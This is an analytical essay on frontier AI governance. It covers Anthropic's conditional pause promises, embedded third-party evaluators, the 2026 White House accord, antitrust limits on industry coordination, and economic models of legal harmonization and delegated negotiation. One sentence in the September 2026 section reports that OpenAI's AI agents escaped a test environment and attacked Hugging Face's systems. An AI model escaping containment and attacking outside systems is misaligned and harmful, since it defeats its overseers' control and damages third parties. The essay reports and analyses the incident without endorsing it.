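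The February revision separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. Instead, it makes three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
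- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards and delay its own models until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" here means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so the two promises to delay do not apply to less advanced models, even dangerous ones.

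Imagine Anthropic builds a highly capable model a year before anyone else and delays it to work on safety. Six months later, a rival with weak safeguards is about to finish a similar model. Anthropic no longer has a significant lead, so its first promise lapses, and the second does not apply because the rival has not contained the risk. Anthropic could then go ahead. If its justification rested largely on risks other companies were already creating, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, would have to approve the Risk Report. Anthropic could also keep waiting, since Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

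Anthropic says it made the change because a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

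A critic in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong objects that Anthropic presented the old policy as unconditional. If Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on equivalent promises from others, the critic argues, it could have said so from the start. The objection gives other parties good reason to doubt that a developer will keep a voluntary promise when doing so becomes difficult, though it does not refute Anthropic's argument about the effects of a lone pause. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between February and July 2026, though it described some of the changes as minor. A government that accepted the policy as equivalent to its own rules would have to check each new version.

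The other two companies can also take rivals' conduct into account. OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). When Google DeepMind assesses the risk of releasing a model, it can consider whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already available, because its own release would then add less risk. Under both provisions, a developer that releases a model with weak safeguards can give others grounds to loosen theirs.

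These conditions could help a joint rule. If the rule bound every company near the frontier and produced convincing evidence of compliance, Anthropic's second promise would commit the company to matching the others. Participation could also lower security costs. Anthropic argues that developers under a credible common regime would not need to protect their model weights from one another, though they would still have to guard against outsiders.

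But the promise covers "all competitors" with highly capable models. An agreement among American companies would not satisfy it if a Chinese developer outside the agreement were about to build such a model with weak safeguards. Anthropic would also judge whether the evidence was strong enough. For a joint rule to hold in these circumstances, the parties would have to commit to following it even when an outsider did not, or agree in advance how far an outsider could go before they were released from it.

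### The September 2026 pledges

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, cited the incident in an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of frontier capabilities. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes his proposal as three escalating steps. In the first, independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. In the later steps, the industry would coordinate the pace of development and governments would cooperate with each other. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised to match the first step.

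These were public statements by executives, and the detailed obligations came later, in contracts with the evaluators. The negotiations were difficult. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports.

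Anthropic chose Faculty, owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial ties to the company they assess, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had also moved in. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report, says they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, apart from a few categories such as customer data and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance. If METR considers the redactions excessive, it can say so publicly.

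OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. His objection seems fair on the published terms, because OpenAI provides internal resources according to the needs of each evaluation.

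METR now works inside both companies, which could eventually make their risks easier to compare. But its team at Anthropic has to keep its work separate even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, and the two companies have agreed to different access and publication terms.

The White House accord of 29 September has more participants but requires less of them, and no one can enforce it in court. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, while the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each signatory promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

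The signatories did not agree on capability levels, the safeguards each level requires or when to pause. They promised to meet regularly to develop standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they did not choose a common auditor or testing method. OpenAI could fulfil the accord while keeping its two cyber levels, and Google DeepMind could do so while keeping its one.

Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for introducing controls by 31 December. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold the first board reviews by then. Auditors will have few established methods to rely on. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety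 nonprofit, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are hard to apply outside the specific settings tested.

### Lobbying and competition law

Differences between companies affect government policy partly through lobbying, because complying with a law costs a developer less if the developer already does what the law requires. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement of SB 53 that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It has also proposed a similar federal law, with published frameworks, reports on new models and an exemption for smaller developers. In a separate proposal, Anthropic said Congress should not override state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's own plan.

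Anthropic argues that legislation prevents companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. That would constrain Anthropic too, so supporting such a law is not necessarily an attempt to hurt competitors. But the French developer Mistral accused some incumbents of promoting regulation that favours them, according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, made a similar complaint. If the United States adopted rules modelled on American companies' frameworks while France and Canada listened to Mistral and Cohere, the three governments could begin negotiations with positions that differ more than their concerns about safety do.

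Developers could try to settle their differences directly, but competition law limits what they can agree. The US Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors that reduce output, and Holland & Knight warns that a coordinated slowdown could count as one. Existing laws protecting joint research cover only part of the risk. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, while Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption.

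The legal risk of an agreement between companies depends heavily on its subject. In 2014, US authorities stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for sharing information about vulnerabilities, but notes that it does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies would therefore face less legal risk if they exchanged warnings about a dangerous technique than if they all agreed to delay their next models by six months.

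Lawyers disagree about whether the riskier kind of agreement is lawful. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and are lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge replies that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. In a European case described in the same report, carmakers worked together on emissions technology, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and paid about $1 billion in fines. That precedent is a greater threat to an agreement that caps safety efforts than to one that sets a minimum and lets each company exceed it.

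Conditional promises such as Anthropic's may partly avoid the problem, since a company can decide on its own to match its rivals' safeguards without signing anything with them. But developers may still be sued. On 18 September, four subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now also known as SpaceXAI). The subscribers accept that a company may slow down on its own but claim that these four companies agreed to do so together. They rely heavily on Amodei's essay and the approving public replies that the other companies' leaders posted the same day.

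## When does a wide gap block agreement?

A government deciding whether to align its AI rules with another country's has to weigh the cost of keeping the difference against the cost of changing its own law. Crettez and colleagues modelled both costs for two countries and asked when a single law would leave them better off. They had trade in mind and thought the model best suited to contract law, tort law and civil procedure, where different rules make cross-border business more expensive. Applying it to AI safety is an inference from their mathematics.

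### The costs in the model

Each country's law is a point on a line, and λ (lambda) is the gap between the two points. In the first version of the model, each country loses one unit for every unit of gap that remains, perhaps because its companies have to comply with two laws. A gap of 5 is therefore a loss of 5 for each country.

A country can change its law, but doing so has an adjustment cost of θ/2 times the square of the distance moved, where θ (theta) is the adjustment weight. If θ is 1, the adjustment cost is 0.5 for a move of one unit, 2 for two units and 8 for four.

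The countries have four options: they can leave both laws alone, each change their own law without an agreement, harmonize the laws by choosing together how far each country should move, or unify them.

Harmonization and unification both add a coordination cost, which the countries split equally. The total cost is half the coordination weight times the square of the amount by which the agreement narrows the gap. The weight is ψu (psi-u) for unification and ψh for harmonization.

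### The limit on unification

The cheapest single law lies halfway between the two existing ones. Each country moves λ/2 and pays an adjustment cost of θ/2 × (λ/2)², or θλ²/8. Because the gap closes completely, the total coordination cost is ψuλ²/2, and each country's half is ψuλ²/4. Adding the two gives:

Cost of unification per country = (θ + 2ψu)λ²/8

If nothing changes, each country pays λ. Unification is at least as good as the status quo only if (θ + 2ψu)λ²/8 is no greater than λ. Dividing both sides by λ and rearranging gives:

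λ ≤ 8/(θ + 2ψu)

Doubling the gap between countries' starting rules doubles the cost of leaving it in place but quadruples the cost of closing it, so beyond some width unification costs more than it saves. Lowering the cost of negotiation helps only up to a limit, because the countries would not unify across a gap wider than 8/θ even if coordination cost nothing.

If θ is 1, ψu is 0.1 and ψh is 0.2, the limit is 8/1.2, or about 6.7. These parameter values are illustrative, since Crettez and colleagues did not estimate the weights from real laws. The table shows each country's cost at three sizes of gap.

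| Gap | Unification | Harmonization | Unilateral change | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.57 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 3.57 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 6.57 | 6.5 | 8 |

A country acting alone changes its rules until the loss from a further small step would equal the gain, which with these numbers happens after one unit. If both countries do this, a gap of 5 shrinks to 3, and each loses 3 from the remaining difference and 0.5 from changing its rules. Under harmonization, each country also considers how its change benefits the other, so each moves about 1.43 units. The gap shrinks to 2.14, but the extra adjustment and the coordination cost slightly outweigh the benefit of the narrower gap.

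At a gap of 3, unification is the best of the four options. At 5, it is still better than doing nothing, but both countries would do better by changing their laws without a treaty. At 8, it is the worst of the four.

When the gap between countries' existing laws exceeds about 4.4, they prefer changing their laws unilaterally to unifying them by treaty. Above 6.7, they would also rather keep their laws as they are than unify them. Someone who compares a treaty only with the status quo will therefore overestimate how often governments want one.

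Unilateral change also leaves countries better off than unification when the gap is below about 2.3, and at a gap of 2 or less it can produce identical laws without any coordination cost. This result depends on Crettez and colleagues' assumption that the countries meet in the middle. If their laws stand at 0 and 1, any common law between those points is stable, because neither country would gain by leaving it. Each would prefer the other to move, so real governments might have to negotiate over where to meet.

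### How far the result depends on the weights

Whether a gap is too wide to close depends on the cost of closing it. If the cost parameter θ rises from 1 to 2, the widest gap worth closing falls from 6.7 to about 3.6, so a gap of 5 is no longer worth closing. For AI rules, this suggests looking at the legal and administrative work needed to remove each difference. Changing the EU's compute threshold takes much less of this work than setting up a new licensing system.

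The case for unification also depends on it having a lower coordination cost than harmonization. If both weights were 0.2, harmonization would always be at least as good as unification, because countries that harmonize can still choose identical laws. Crettez and colleagues justify the lower weight partly by treating unification as a sign of political unity, whose benefit offsets some of the cost of negotiating. That may be reasonable for members of the EU, but it is harder to defend for the United States and China, which might find a shared AI law politically embarrassing.

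*The Paradox of Legal Unification* (Crettez and Musy, 2021), by two of the same economists, describes a related difficulty. Unification is reported never to be the usual cooperative outcome in the games that economists use to study legal standardization, even though governments do sometimes unify their laws. Making the countries care about each other's welfare solved the problem only in a very peculiar case. The countries did reach a uniform law in a Berge equilibrium, in which each player makes the choice that is best for the other. It is a lot to expect governments to choose this way when they are negotiating over a strategic technology.

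Small changes in the coordination weights can also reverse the ranking of the other options. In the table, unilateral change beats harmonization by 0.07. If ψh were 0.15 instead of 0.2, harmonization would win by about 0.04 at the two wider gaps. If both coordination weights were somewhat above θ/6, which is about 0.17 here, the countries would prefer to act alone at every gap. So the table is weak evidence for choosing unilateral change over harmonization.

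The governments in the model also look only one period ahead, as if officials cared only about their own term. Crettez and colleagues acknowledge that governments with a longer view might prefer an option that is more burdensome at first but removes the difference sooner.

In the example with a gap of 8, unification costs each country 9.6 in the first period and nothing afterwards. Unilateral change costs each country 6.5 in the first period and 4.5 in the second, a total of 11, and still leaves a gap of 4. Harmonization costs about 10.3 over two periods. A government that counted both periods equally would therefore choose unification, even though it looked like the worst option over one period, so the gap would not be too wide for that government.

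### When the size of the gap makes no difference

The limit on λ comes from assuming that the cost of difference rises in proportion to the gap. Crettez and colleagues also examine a version in which the cost rises with the square of the gap, so each country's cost is λ²/2 if nothing changes.

The cost of unification stays the same because no difference remains to add to it. Equation 9 of the paper correctly gives this cost as (θ + 2ψu)λ²/8. A later line misprints 2ψu as 4ψu, but each country pays only half the coordination cost.

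Unification now beats the status quo if (θ + 2ψu)λ²/8 is less than λ²/2. The λ² cancels, leaving θ + 2ψu < 4, or ψu < (4 − θ)/2, so the size of the gap between the laws doesn't affect the result. With θ at 1, unification is better than no change whenever ψu is below 1.5.

| Gap | Unification | Harmonization | Unilateral change | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 3.24 | 2.78 | 12.5 |
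| 8 | 9.6 | 8.30 | 7.11 | 32 |

With these costs, unilateral change is always cheaper than unification, even if coordination is free. Without coordination costs, unification costs each country θλ²/8, while unilateral change costs θ(1 + θ)λ²/[2(2 + θ)²]. The second amount is smaller because (2 + θ)² exceeds 4(1 + θ) by θ². When costs rise with the square of the difference, a small remaining difference costs very little, so closing the last part of the gap is not worth the expense.

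A wide gap blocks unification if the cost of removing a difference grows faster, as the gap widens, than the cost of living with it. If both grow at the same rate, a wide gap is no more of an obstacle than a narrow one. This is why the two versions lead to different answers.

The cost of having different AI rules could plausibly keep rising as the rules diverge, or it could level off. If two governments use different incident-report forms, a developer may pay a little more for each item that differs, which resembles the proportional case. But if their laws differ so much that the developer withholds its model from one country, further differences may add almost nothing to the cost. If the cost of difference stops rising once it reaches 3, the limit on unification falls from 6.7 to about 4.5, with the same weights as before.

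Costs could also rise steeply as the gap widens. Companies might tolerate small differences but move dangerous work abroad once another country's rules become much weaker than those at home. The squared version would then be more accurate.

The cost of adjustment also does not have to rise with the square of the change. A new licensing agency needs offices, technical staff and lawyers whether the country previously had a weak reporting law or no law at all. If adjustment is mostly a fixed expense, a wider gap can make unification more attractive, because the same expense removes a larger difference.

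### When one country finds change harder

The two countries in these examples have the same adjustment weight. Real governments may have different weights, and the law with the smallest total burden could then require too much of one of them.

Suppose θ is 1 for State A and 3 for State B. The gap is 4, difference costs are proportional to it, and ψu is still 0.1. The total cost is lowest if State A moves three units and State B moves one. State A's cost would then be 4.9, more than the 4 it would bear if nothing changed. State B's cost would be only 1.9.

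State A would refuse that rule, but both states could accept one closer to State A's existing law. If State A moves 2.5 units and State B moves 1.5, their costs are about 3.5 and 3.8. Both are better off than under the status quo, although their total cost is 7.3, compared with 6.8 under the rule State A would refuse.

This arrangement rewards State B for finding change difficult, which gives governments a reason to make change harder for themselves before negotiations begin. An acceptable compromise can also waste some of the benefit of cooperation, though the waste is small here because any point between the two laws would make a workable common law.

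### When two designs do not blend

Some rules have no workable midpoint. If half of a country's drivers kept to the left and half to the right, everybody would be worse off than under either rule. Urpelainen (2009), in *All or Nothing*, studies international negotiations with this problem and argues that national product standards often differ so much in design that governments cannot simply blend them.

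Urpelainen calls the problem inefficient compromise. The parties either cannot divide the gains from cooperation in a way that reflects their bargaining power, or lose part of those gains by doing so. In his simplest example, two countries compete for something that is worth 1 to a country that gets all of it, but only ¼ to a country that gets half. Both would prefer a coin toss for the whole, worth ½ to each on average, to an equal split.

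The loser of the toss gets nothing, so each country would still rather have half than lose. But if a blended standard works badly and both countries have to pay for new laws, each might prefer even the other's design to the blend.

Choosing one existing design avoids the bad blend but puts the whole adjustment cost on one country. Urpelainen also models this case, in which two countries have incompatible regulations and one would have to switch. Each gains g from having compatible rules, but switching costs 1 and g is less than 1, so neither will switch on its own. If g is 0.7, they gain 1.4 together, so the country that keeps its law could compensate the other and still benefit. If g is 0.4, they gain only 0.8 together, so no payment between them can make the switch worthwhile, and they are better off overall leaving their laws different.

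Urpelainen's main case is the regulation of chemicals. In 1977, the United States and the European Community began negotiating in the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. American law required companies to notify officials before manufacturing a new chemical and let the officials decide which data they needed. The Community's law, adopted during the talks, required companies to notify officials before marketing a new chemical and set a fixed list of tests. The negotiators found a compromise on the tests in 1980, but the new Reagan administration refused to endorse it in 1981. The two sides also negotiated in the OECD over how laboratories should produce test data. They agreed fairly easily on this subject, on which the Europeans had few rules to change.

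The comparison is useful because the parties, the period and the organization were the same, but it doesn't isolate the effect of incompatible laws. The United States had changed presidents, American manufacturers had lobbied against the compromise, and the governments held stronger views about notification than about laboratory practice. Urpelainen interviewed 25 officials and industry representatives, but not until 2008, almost three decades later. He presents the case as a check on whether his theory is plausible. The case also doesn't show that the 1980 compromise was worse for both sides than adopting either law.

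Urpelainen finds some broader evidence in international arbitration that governments do not always want to compromise. He cites a historical survey by A. M. Stuyt, who documented 451 arbitrations between states and found a clear winner in 225. Only 30 were, with reasonable certainty, compromises. The others had no award, an unavailable one or an unclear result. Urpelainen suggests that states use arbitration as a kind of lottery when a compromise would waste too much of what they are disputing. But courts and tribunals often produce winners because they rule on legal claims, so the pattern only weakly supports his explanation.

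### Licensing against disclosure

Licensing and disclosure only partly fit Urpelainen's account. State A requires developers to get a licence before releasing a large model, while State B requires them only to publish a report. A waiting period could combine the two rules. The developer would publish its report two months before release, and officials would review it but could not refuse permission.

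State A would still need reviewers but would lose its veto. State B would have to hire reviewers and make its developers wait, but nobody could stop a dangerous release. Each state might therefore get the burdens of the other's system without that system's main benefit.

Whether the blend, the waiting period, is worth having depends on how much the states value it. Suppose that, compared with leaving both laws alone, a common licensing law would be worth 6 to State A and 1 to State B, and a common disclosure law would be worth 1 to State A and 6 to State B. A coin toss between the two laws would be worth 3.5 to each on average. If each state valued the waiting period at 3, both would prefer the coin toss, and the waiting period would be an inefficient compromise in Urpelainen's sense. If each valued it at less than 1, both would prefer even the other state's law. If each valued it at 4, both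 would prefer it to the coin toss, and Urpelainen's problem would not arise.

The waiting period could be worth that much if officials can act on what they learn. They might persuade the developer to delay, warn hospitals and banks about a new kind of cyberattack, or go to court under another law. Without any of these options, the waiting period would give State A little more than time to prepare.

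The European Commission can order a model's withdrawal after release. A similar power could be a better compromise for models that run only on the developer's own computers, because the developer can obey by cutting off access. State A would get much of the protection it wants, though not against harm that occurs before the order, and State B's developers would not have to wait for a licence.

This compromise works much less well for models with published weights, because nobody can recall them. For these models, State A needs the power to refuse permission before release, and it is hard to grant that power only partly. Urpelainen's problem therefore applies more strongly to open-weight models than to models a company keeps on its own servers.

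The states could also limit the veto to certain models instead of weakening it. They might require a licence for models that give substantial help with biological weapons in agreed tests, and a published report for all others. Officials would then have a full veto where State A considers it most important, and most of State B's developers would need no permission. The states would still have to agree on the tests and on what counts as substantial help.

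A law can require both disclosure and licensing, so State B could accept licences for a few dangerous models if State A agreed to make its confidential safety evidence public. The Crettez model cannot represent this trade because it represents each country's whole law by one position on a line. A negotiator who thought about the dispute this way might look for a weaker veto and overlook the trade.

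### Values, information and other countries

The assumption that countries care only about costs excludes some of the hardest disputes. In *On Legal Cooperation and the Dynamics of Legal Convergence*, an earlier version of the analysis, Crettez, Deffains and Musy (2010) state that neither country prefers any particular law for its own sake. They see the main obstacle as the cost of change for social laws, but as moral disagreement for the death penalty. The model covers State B's objection to licensing if the objection is to the expense, but a lower adjustment cost will not persuade State B if it believes that no government should decide which software people may publish.

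The model also assumes that changing a law is equally hard whether a government acts alone or under an agreement. But Crettez and colleagues note that voters may resent a law that seems imposed from abroad, and cite the French and Dutch votes against the proposed EU constitution in 2005. They add that in other cases, politicians can overcome resistance at home by saying that an international commitment leaves them no choice. A treaty could therefore make an AI law either harder or easier to pass.

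Each country in the model knows the other's law and costs. In real negotiations, State B might greatly overstate what it expects a licensing agency to cost in order to get a better deal from State A. State A could believe an inflated claim and concede too much, or reject a true one and lose an agreement that would have helped both. It could make either mistake even when the gap is narrow enough for unification to be worthwhile.

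Adding more countries changes the problem again. The 2010 paper by Crettez and colleagues summarizes work by Baniak and Grajzl on many jurisdictions that lack full information about each other's preferences. Baniak and Grajzl found that a central authority's attempt to harmonize laws was justified only if the links between jurisdictions were uneven, as when a group wants to match one member but does not know that member's circumstances. The United States might be that member in AI, because many governments want access to American models but cannot predict what Congress will do.

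When many countries negotiate, they can also form rival groups. Urpelainen shows that two coalitions may each commit to their own policy for fear that the other will commit first. Both can end up worse off than if binding commitments had been impossible. For AI, one group might commit to licensing and another to disclosure, each hoping that the remaining countries will follow. A gap that two governments could have closed might then remain because neither group can safely give way.

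For AI safety, the Crettez model's most serious omission is harm to people outside the two countries. Costs in the model come from differences between laws and from changing them, so two countries with equally weak safety rules have no gap and no costs. If an AI model released under those rules helped criminals shut down hospitals in a third country, neither government's costs would include that harm.

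Counting such harm could change which option is best. In the first table, at a gap of 5, unification costs the two governments 0.5 more in total than unilateral change. A single strict law would still be better overall if it spared other countries over 0.5 more harm than unilateral change would, even though both governments would save money by acting alone.

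## Why is a negotiator's delegated authority not enough?

In the two-country model, each country decides as if it were one person. Real governments send negotiators, whose delegated authority covers only their mandate and usually ends when the agreement is signed. Wider authority can shorten the talks, reduce the number of people who can veto a deal and make an offer more credible. But a legislature still has to pass the new law the deal requires, and that law costs just as much to carry out.

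Suppose State B, which requires only a published report, lets its negotiator accept State A's licensing rule without consulting any ministry. The two states might sign within a month instead of a year, but State B would still have to pass a licensing law and hire people who can judge safety evidence. If its parliament refused to fund these hires, State B would have nobody to issue the licences the agreement requires.

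### An ideal delegate in the two-country model

Crettez and colleagues' model has no negotiators, but its equations imply a limit on what even an ideal one could achieve. Suppose both countries let a single delegate decide, and this delegate knows their costs, wants to minimize the total and can reach a deal without spending time or money. Both coordination costs are then zero. The adjustment weight θ is 1, and the cost of difference is proportional to the gap.

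Narrowing the gap by one unit saves each country one unit, or two in total. The further a country's law has moved, the more the next step costs: after a move of m units, a small further step costs m per unit. The delegate therefore moves each country's law two units, because going further would cost more than the two per unit it saves. The two moves narrow the gap by four units.

The delegate chooses a single rule only if the starting gap is 4 or less. A gap of 5 shrinks to 1, and a gap of 8 shrinks to 4.

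| Starting gap | Gap the delegate leaves | Cost per country with the delegate | Cost per country of a single rule | Cost per country of unilateral change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3.125 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6.5 |

The delegate improves on unilateral change, but by only 0.5 for each country at the two wider gaps. At a gap of 8, a single rule would be as bad for the countries as leaving both laws unchanged.

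Making adjustment easier, which means lowering θ, would do more to bring the countries to one rule. The delegate closes gaps of up to 4/θ, so θ would have to fall to 0.8 to close a gap of 5 completely, and to 0.5 to close a gap of 8. The delegate could also return in the next period, when the remaining gap of 1 or 4 would be small enough to close, so the limit applies to a single round of legal change.

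All of this is inferred from the model, not observed in real negotiators, and nobody has measured θ for an AI law. The calculation also holds θ fixed, but delegation might change it. Crettez and colleagues point out that a country can use negotiations to keep the rules its citizens care about most, which could make the other changes easier to accept.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam began the study of two-level games in 1988, in which a negotiator bargains with foreign governments and also with the people at home who must approve the result. Meunier, in *What Single Voice?* (2000), describes a country's win set as all the agreements that its domestic constituencies would ratify. Two countries will both ratify an agreement only if it falls within both win sets.

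Suppose State A's parliament would accept any law that lets officials stop a dangerous model, before or after its release. State B's parliament would accept anything short of a veto before release. The win sets overlap, because a power to order the withdrawal of a released model would satisfy both parliaments. If State B's parliament would instead accept only published reports, the win sets would not overlap. Its negotiator could then have full power to sign and still sign an agreement that parliament would reject.

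A small win set can be useful in bargaining. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a negotiator who plainly cannot concede may get more from the other side. Meunier writes that American negotiators have often warned their counterparts that Congress might reject a deal. Governments can also create such obstacles deliberately. Crettez and colleagues mention national referendums as a possible barrier to laws agreed abroad. But a negotiator who uses this tactic risks reaching no agreement, and the researchers Meunier cites found that governments had not used it much.

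### How EU voting rules change the bargain

The European Commission negotiates trade agreements for the EU under a mandate from the Council of the European Union, where the member governments vote. Hugo Paemen, who led the EU's negotiators in the Uruguay Round of world trade talks, complained that member governments revealed their bottom line while agreeing on the mandate. He also thought the EU moved too slowly in the final hours, when negotiators make most of their deals.

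Following Kalypso Nicolaïdis, Meunier divides the power that member governments give the Commission into three parts. Flexibility is how much the instructions leave open, autonomy is how far the governments stay out of the talks, and authority is the negotiator's ability to deliver what he or she promises. A negotiator can have a lot of one and little of another. For example, a negotiator with vague instructions has flexibility, but has little authority if the agreement will be difficult to ratify.

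The effect of these powers depends on which side wants change. In a simple example, three EU member states with equal votes want to cut farm subsidies by 5%, 20% and 40%, while the United States demands 60%. If every member has a veto, the EU's offer is 5%. If two votes out of three are enough, the offer is 20%, because the two members that want larger cuts can outvote the one that wants 5%. Requiring unanimity therefore makes the EU a tougher bargainer but also makes an agreement less likely.

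When the EU wants another country to change its rules, that country can refuse. Meunier's model predicts that the result will be whatever that country prefers, regardless of which voting rule the EU uses or how much freedom it gives the Commission. Majority voting still makes it easier for the EU to raise the demand, and it can strengthen the EU's bargaining position if the EU can retaliate.

The Uruguay Round's farm talks show how a negotiator's power can grow and then shrink. In May 1992, the Council reformed the European Community's farm policy, which gave the Commission a more flexible mandate. In November, the Commission's negotiators met the Americans at Blair House in Washington and offered to cut the volume of subsidized exports by 21%. France accused them of exceeding their mandate and spent much of 1993 trying to restore its veto and reopen the deal. The final agreement was more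 favourable to France than the Blair House accord.

Meunier attributes both the accord and its renegotiation largely to changes in the Commission's freedom and in the voting rules. Her model treats the governments' preferences as fixed, but they were changing in 1993. French voters had elected a new government after a campaign that featured the accord, and the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, said he shared some French concerns. The case is therefore better evidence that a negotiator's authority can weaken after a deal than that voting rules alone decided the outcome. Another factor was that the Community had changed its own farm policy before its negotiators could offer more abroad.

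### A delegate who knows more than the government

A government may delegate because its officials know more than its leaders about the cost of an agreement. In *Delegated Bargaining*, Kosterina (2021) models a leader who can negotiate in person or send a better-informed agent. The agent's interests differ from the leader's, partly because the agent gets credit only for a deal made by the agent. A foreign government makes all the offers, and the leader can take over the talks in any round.

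A simplified example with one offer and no bias shows why a delegate can help. Suppose an AI agreement is equally likely to cost State B 0.3 or 0.7 to carry out, and State A offers benefits worth 0.55. A leader who knows only the average cost, 0.5, would accept and gain 0.05 on average. An expert who knows the true cost would accept only if it were 0.3, and would gain 0.125 on average.

In Kosterina's full model, delegates settle for worse terms than the leader would accept in the same circumstances, but they make a deal only when the cost is low enough. The model has some equilibria, or stable patterns of play, with immediate agreement and others with delay. In those with delay, the foreign government first makes an offer that only delegates with low costs accept, then raises its offers slowly. It can wait because the leader may take over and make a deal at once.

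In this model, a leader benefits from leaving the talks to an agent only at the start. The leader would do better to delegate permanently, but cannot make a binding promise to do so. A head of government who might settle everything at a summit could therefore weaken the officials doing the negotiating.

Kosterina illustrates the model with the talks over Iran's nuclear programme, which made little progress until a government more eager for a deal took charge of them in 2013. An agreement followed in 2015. The timing fits the model, but other things also changed in those years, so the example doesn't show how much of the effect was due to the new negotiators.

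The agent in this model can accept an offer without anyone's approval, so delay can occur even when no ratification is required. The agent knows what the agreement will cost but cannot reduce it. If licensing is too expensive for State B, a well-informed agent will turn it down sooner.

### Delegation to a committee

Governments can also delegate the decision itself to an international committee. Urpelainen finds that this cannot leave either state worse off in bilateral talks. A possible explanation is that each state can refuse to delegate, so neither has to accept less than it would get by bargaining without the committee.

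With more states, the result is certain only under particular conditions, such as a requirement of unanimity. Without them, delegation can hurt some states, or even all of them. Suppose States A and B create a committee that adopts a common licence, and State C's companies depend on customers in both countries. State C might have been better off with the old disagreement, but it could not stop the other two from delegating. If State C joins a rival committee, the competing coalitions described earlier could form, which can leave every member worse off.

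A unanimity rule protects State C but restores its veto. Governments designing an AI committee therefore have to choose between faster decisions and protection for members that might lose from them. Either way, each member will still have to change its own law if the committee adopts a rule that differs from it.

### The mandate for the AI convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention is an example of these limits in AI negotiations. The talks included the organization's 46 member states, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission negotiated for the EU, but the EU's member states also took part because they all belong to the Council of Europe.

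The European Commission proposed its own instructions in August 2022. Its *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022) lists 24 aims, including that the convention be "fully compatible" with the proposed AI Act, set clear rules for public bodies and companies, and include a clause letting EU members keep applying EU law among themselves. Parties would also be free to protect people more strongly than the convention required.

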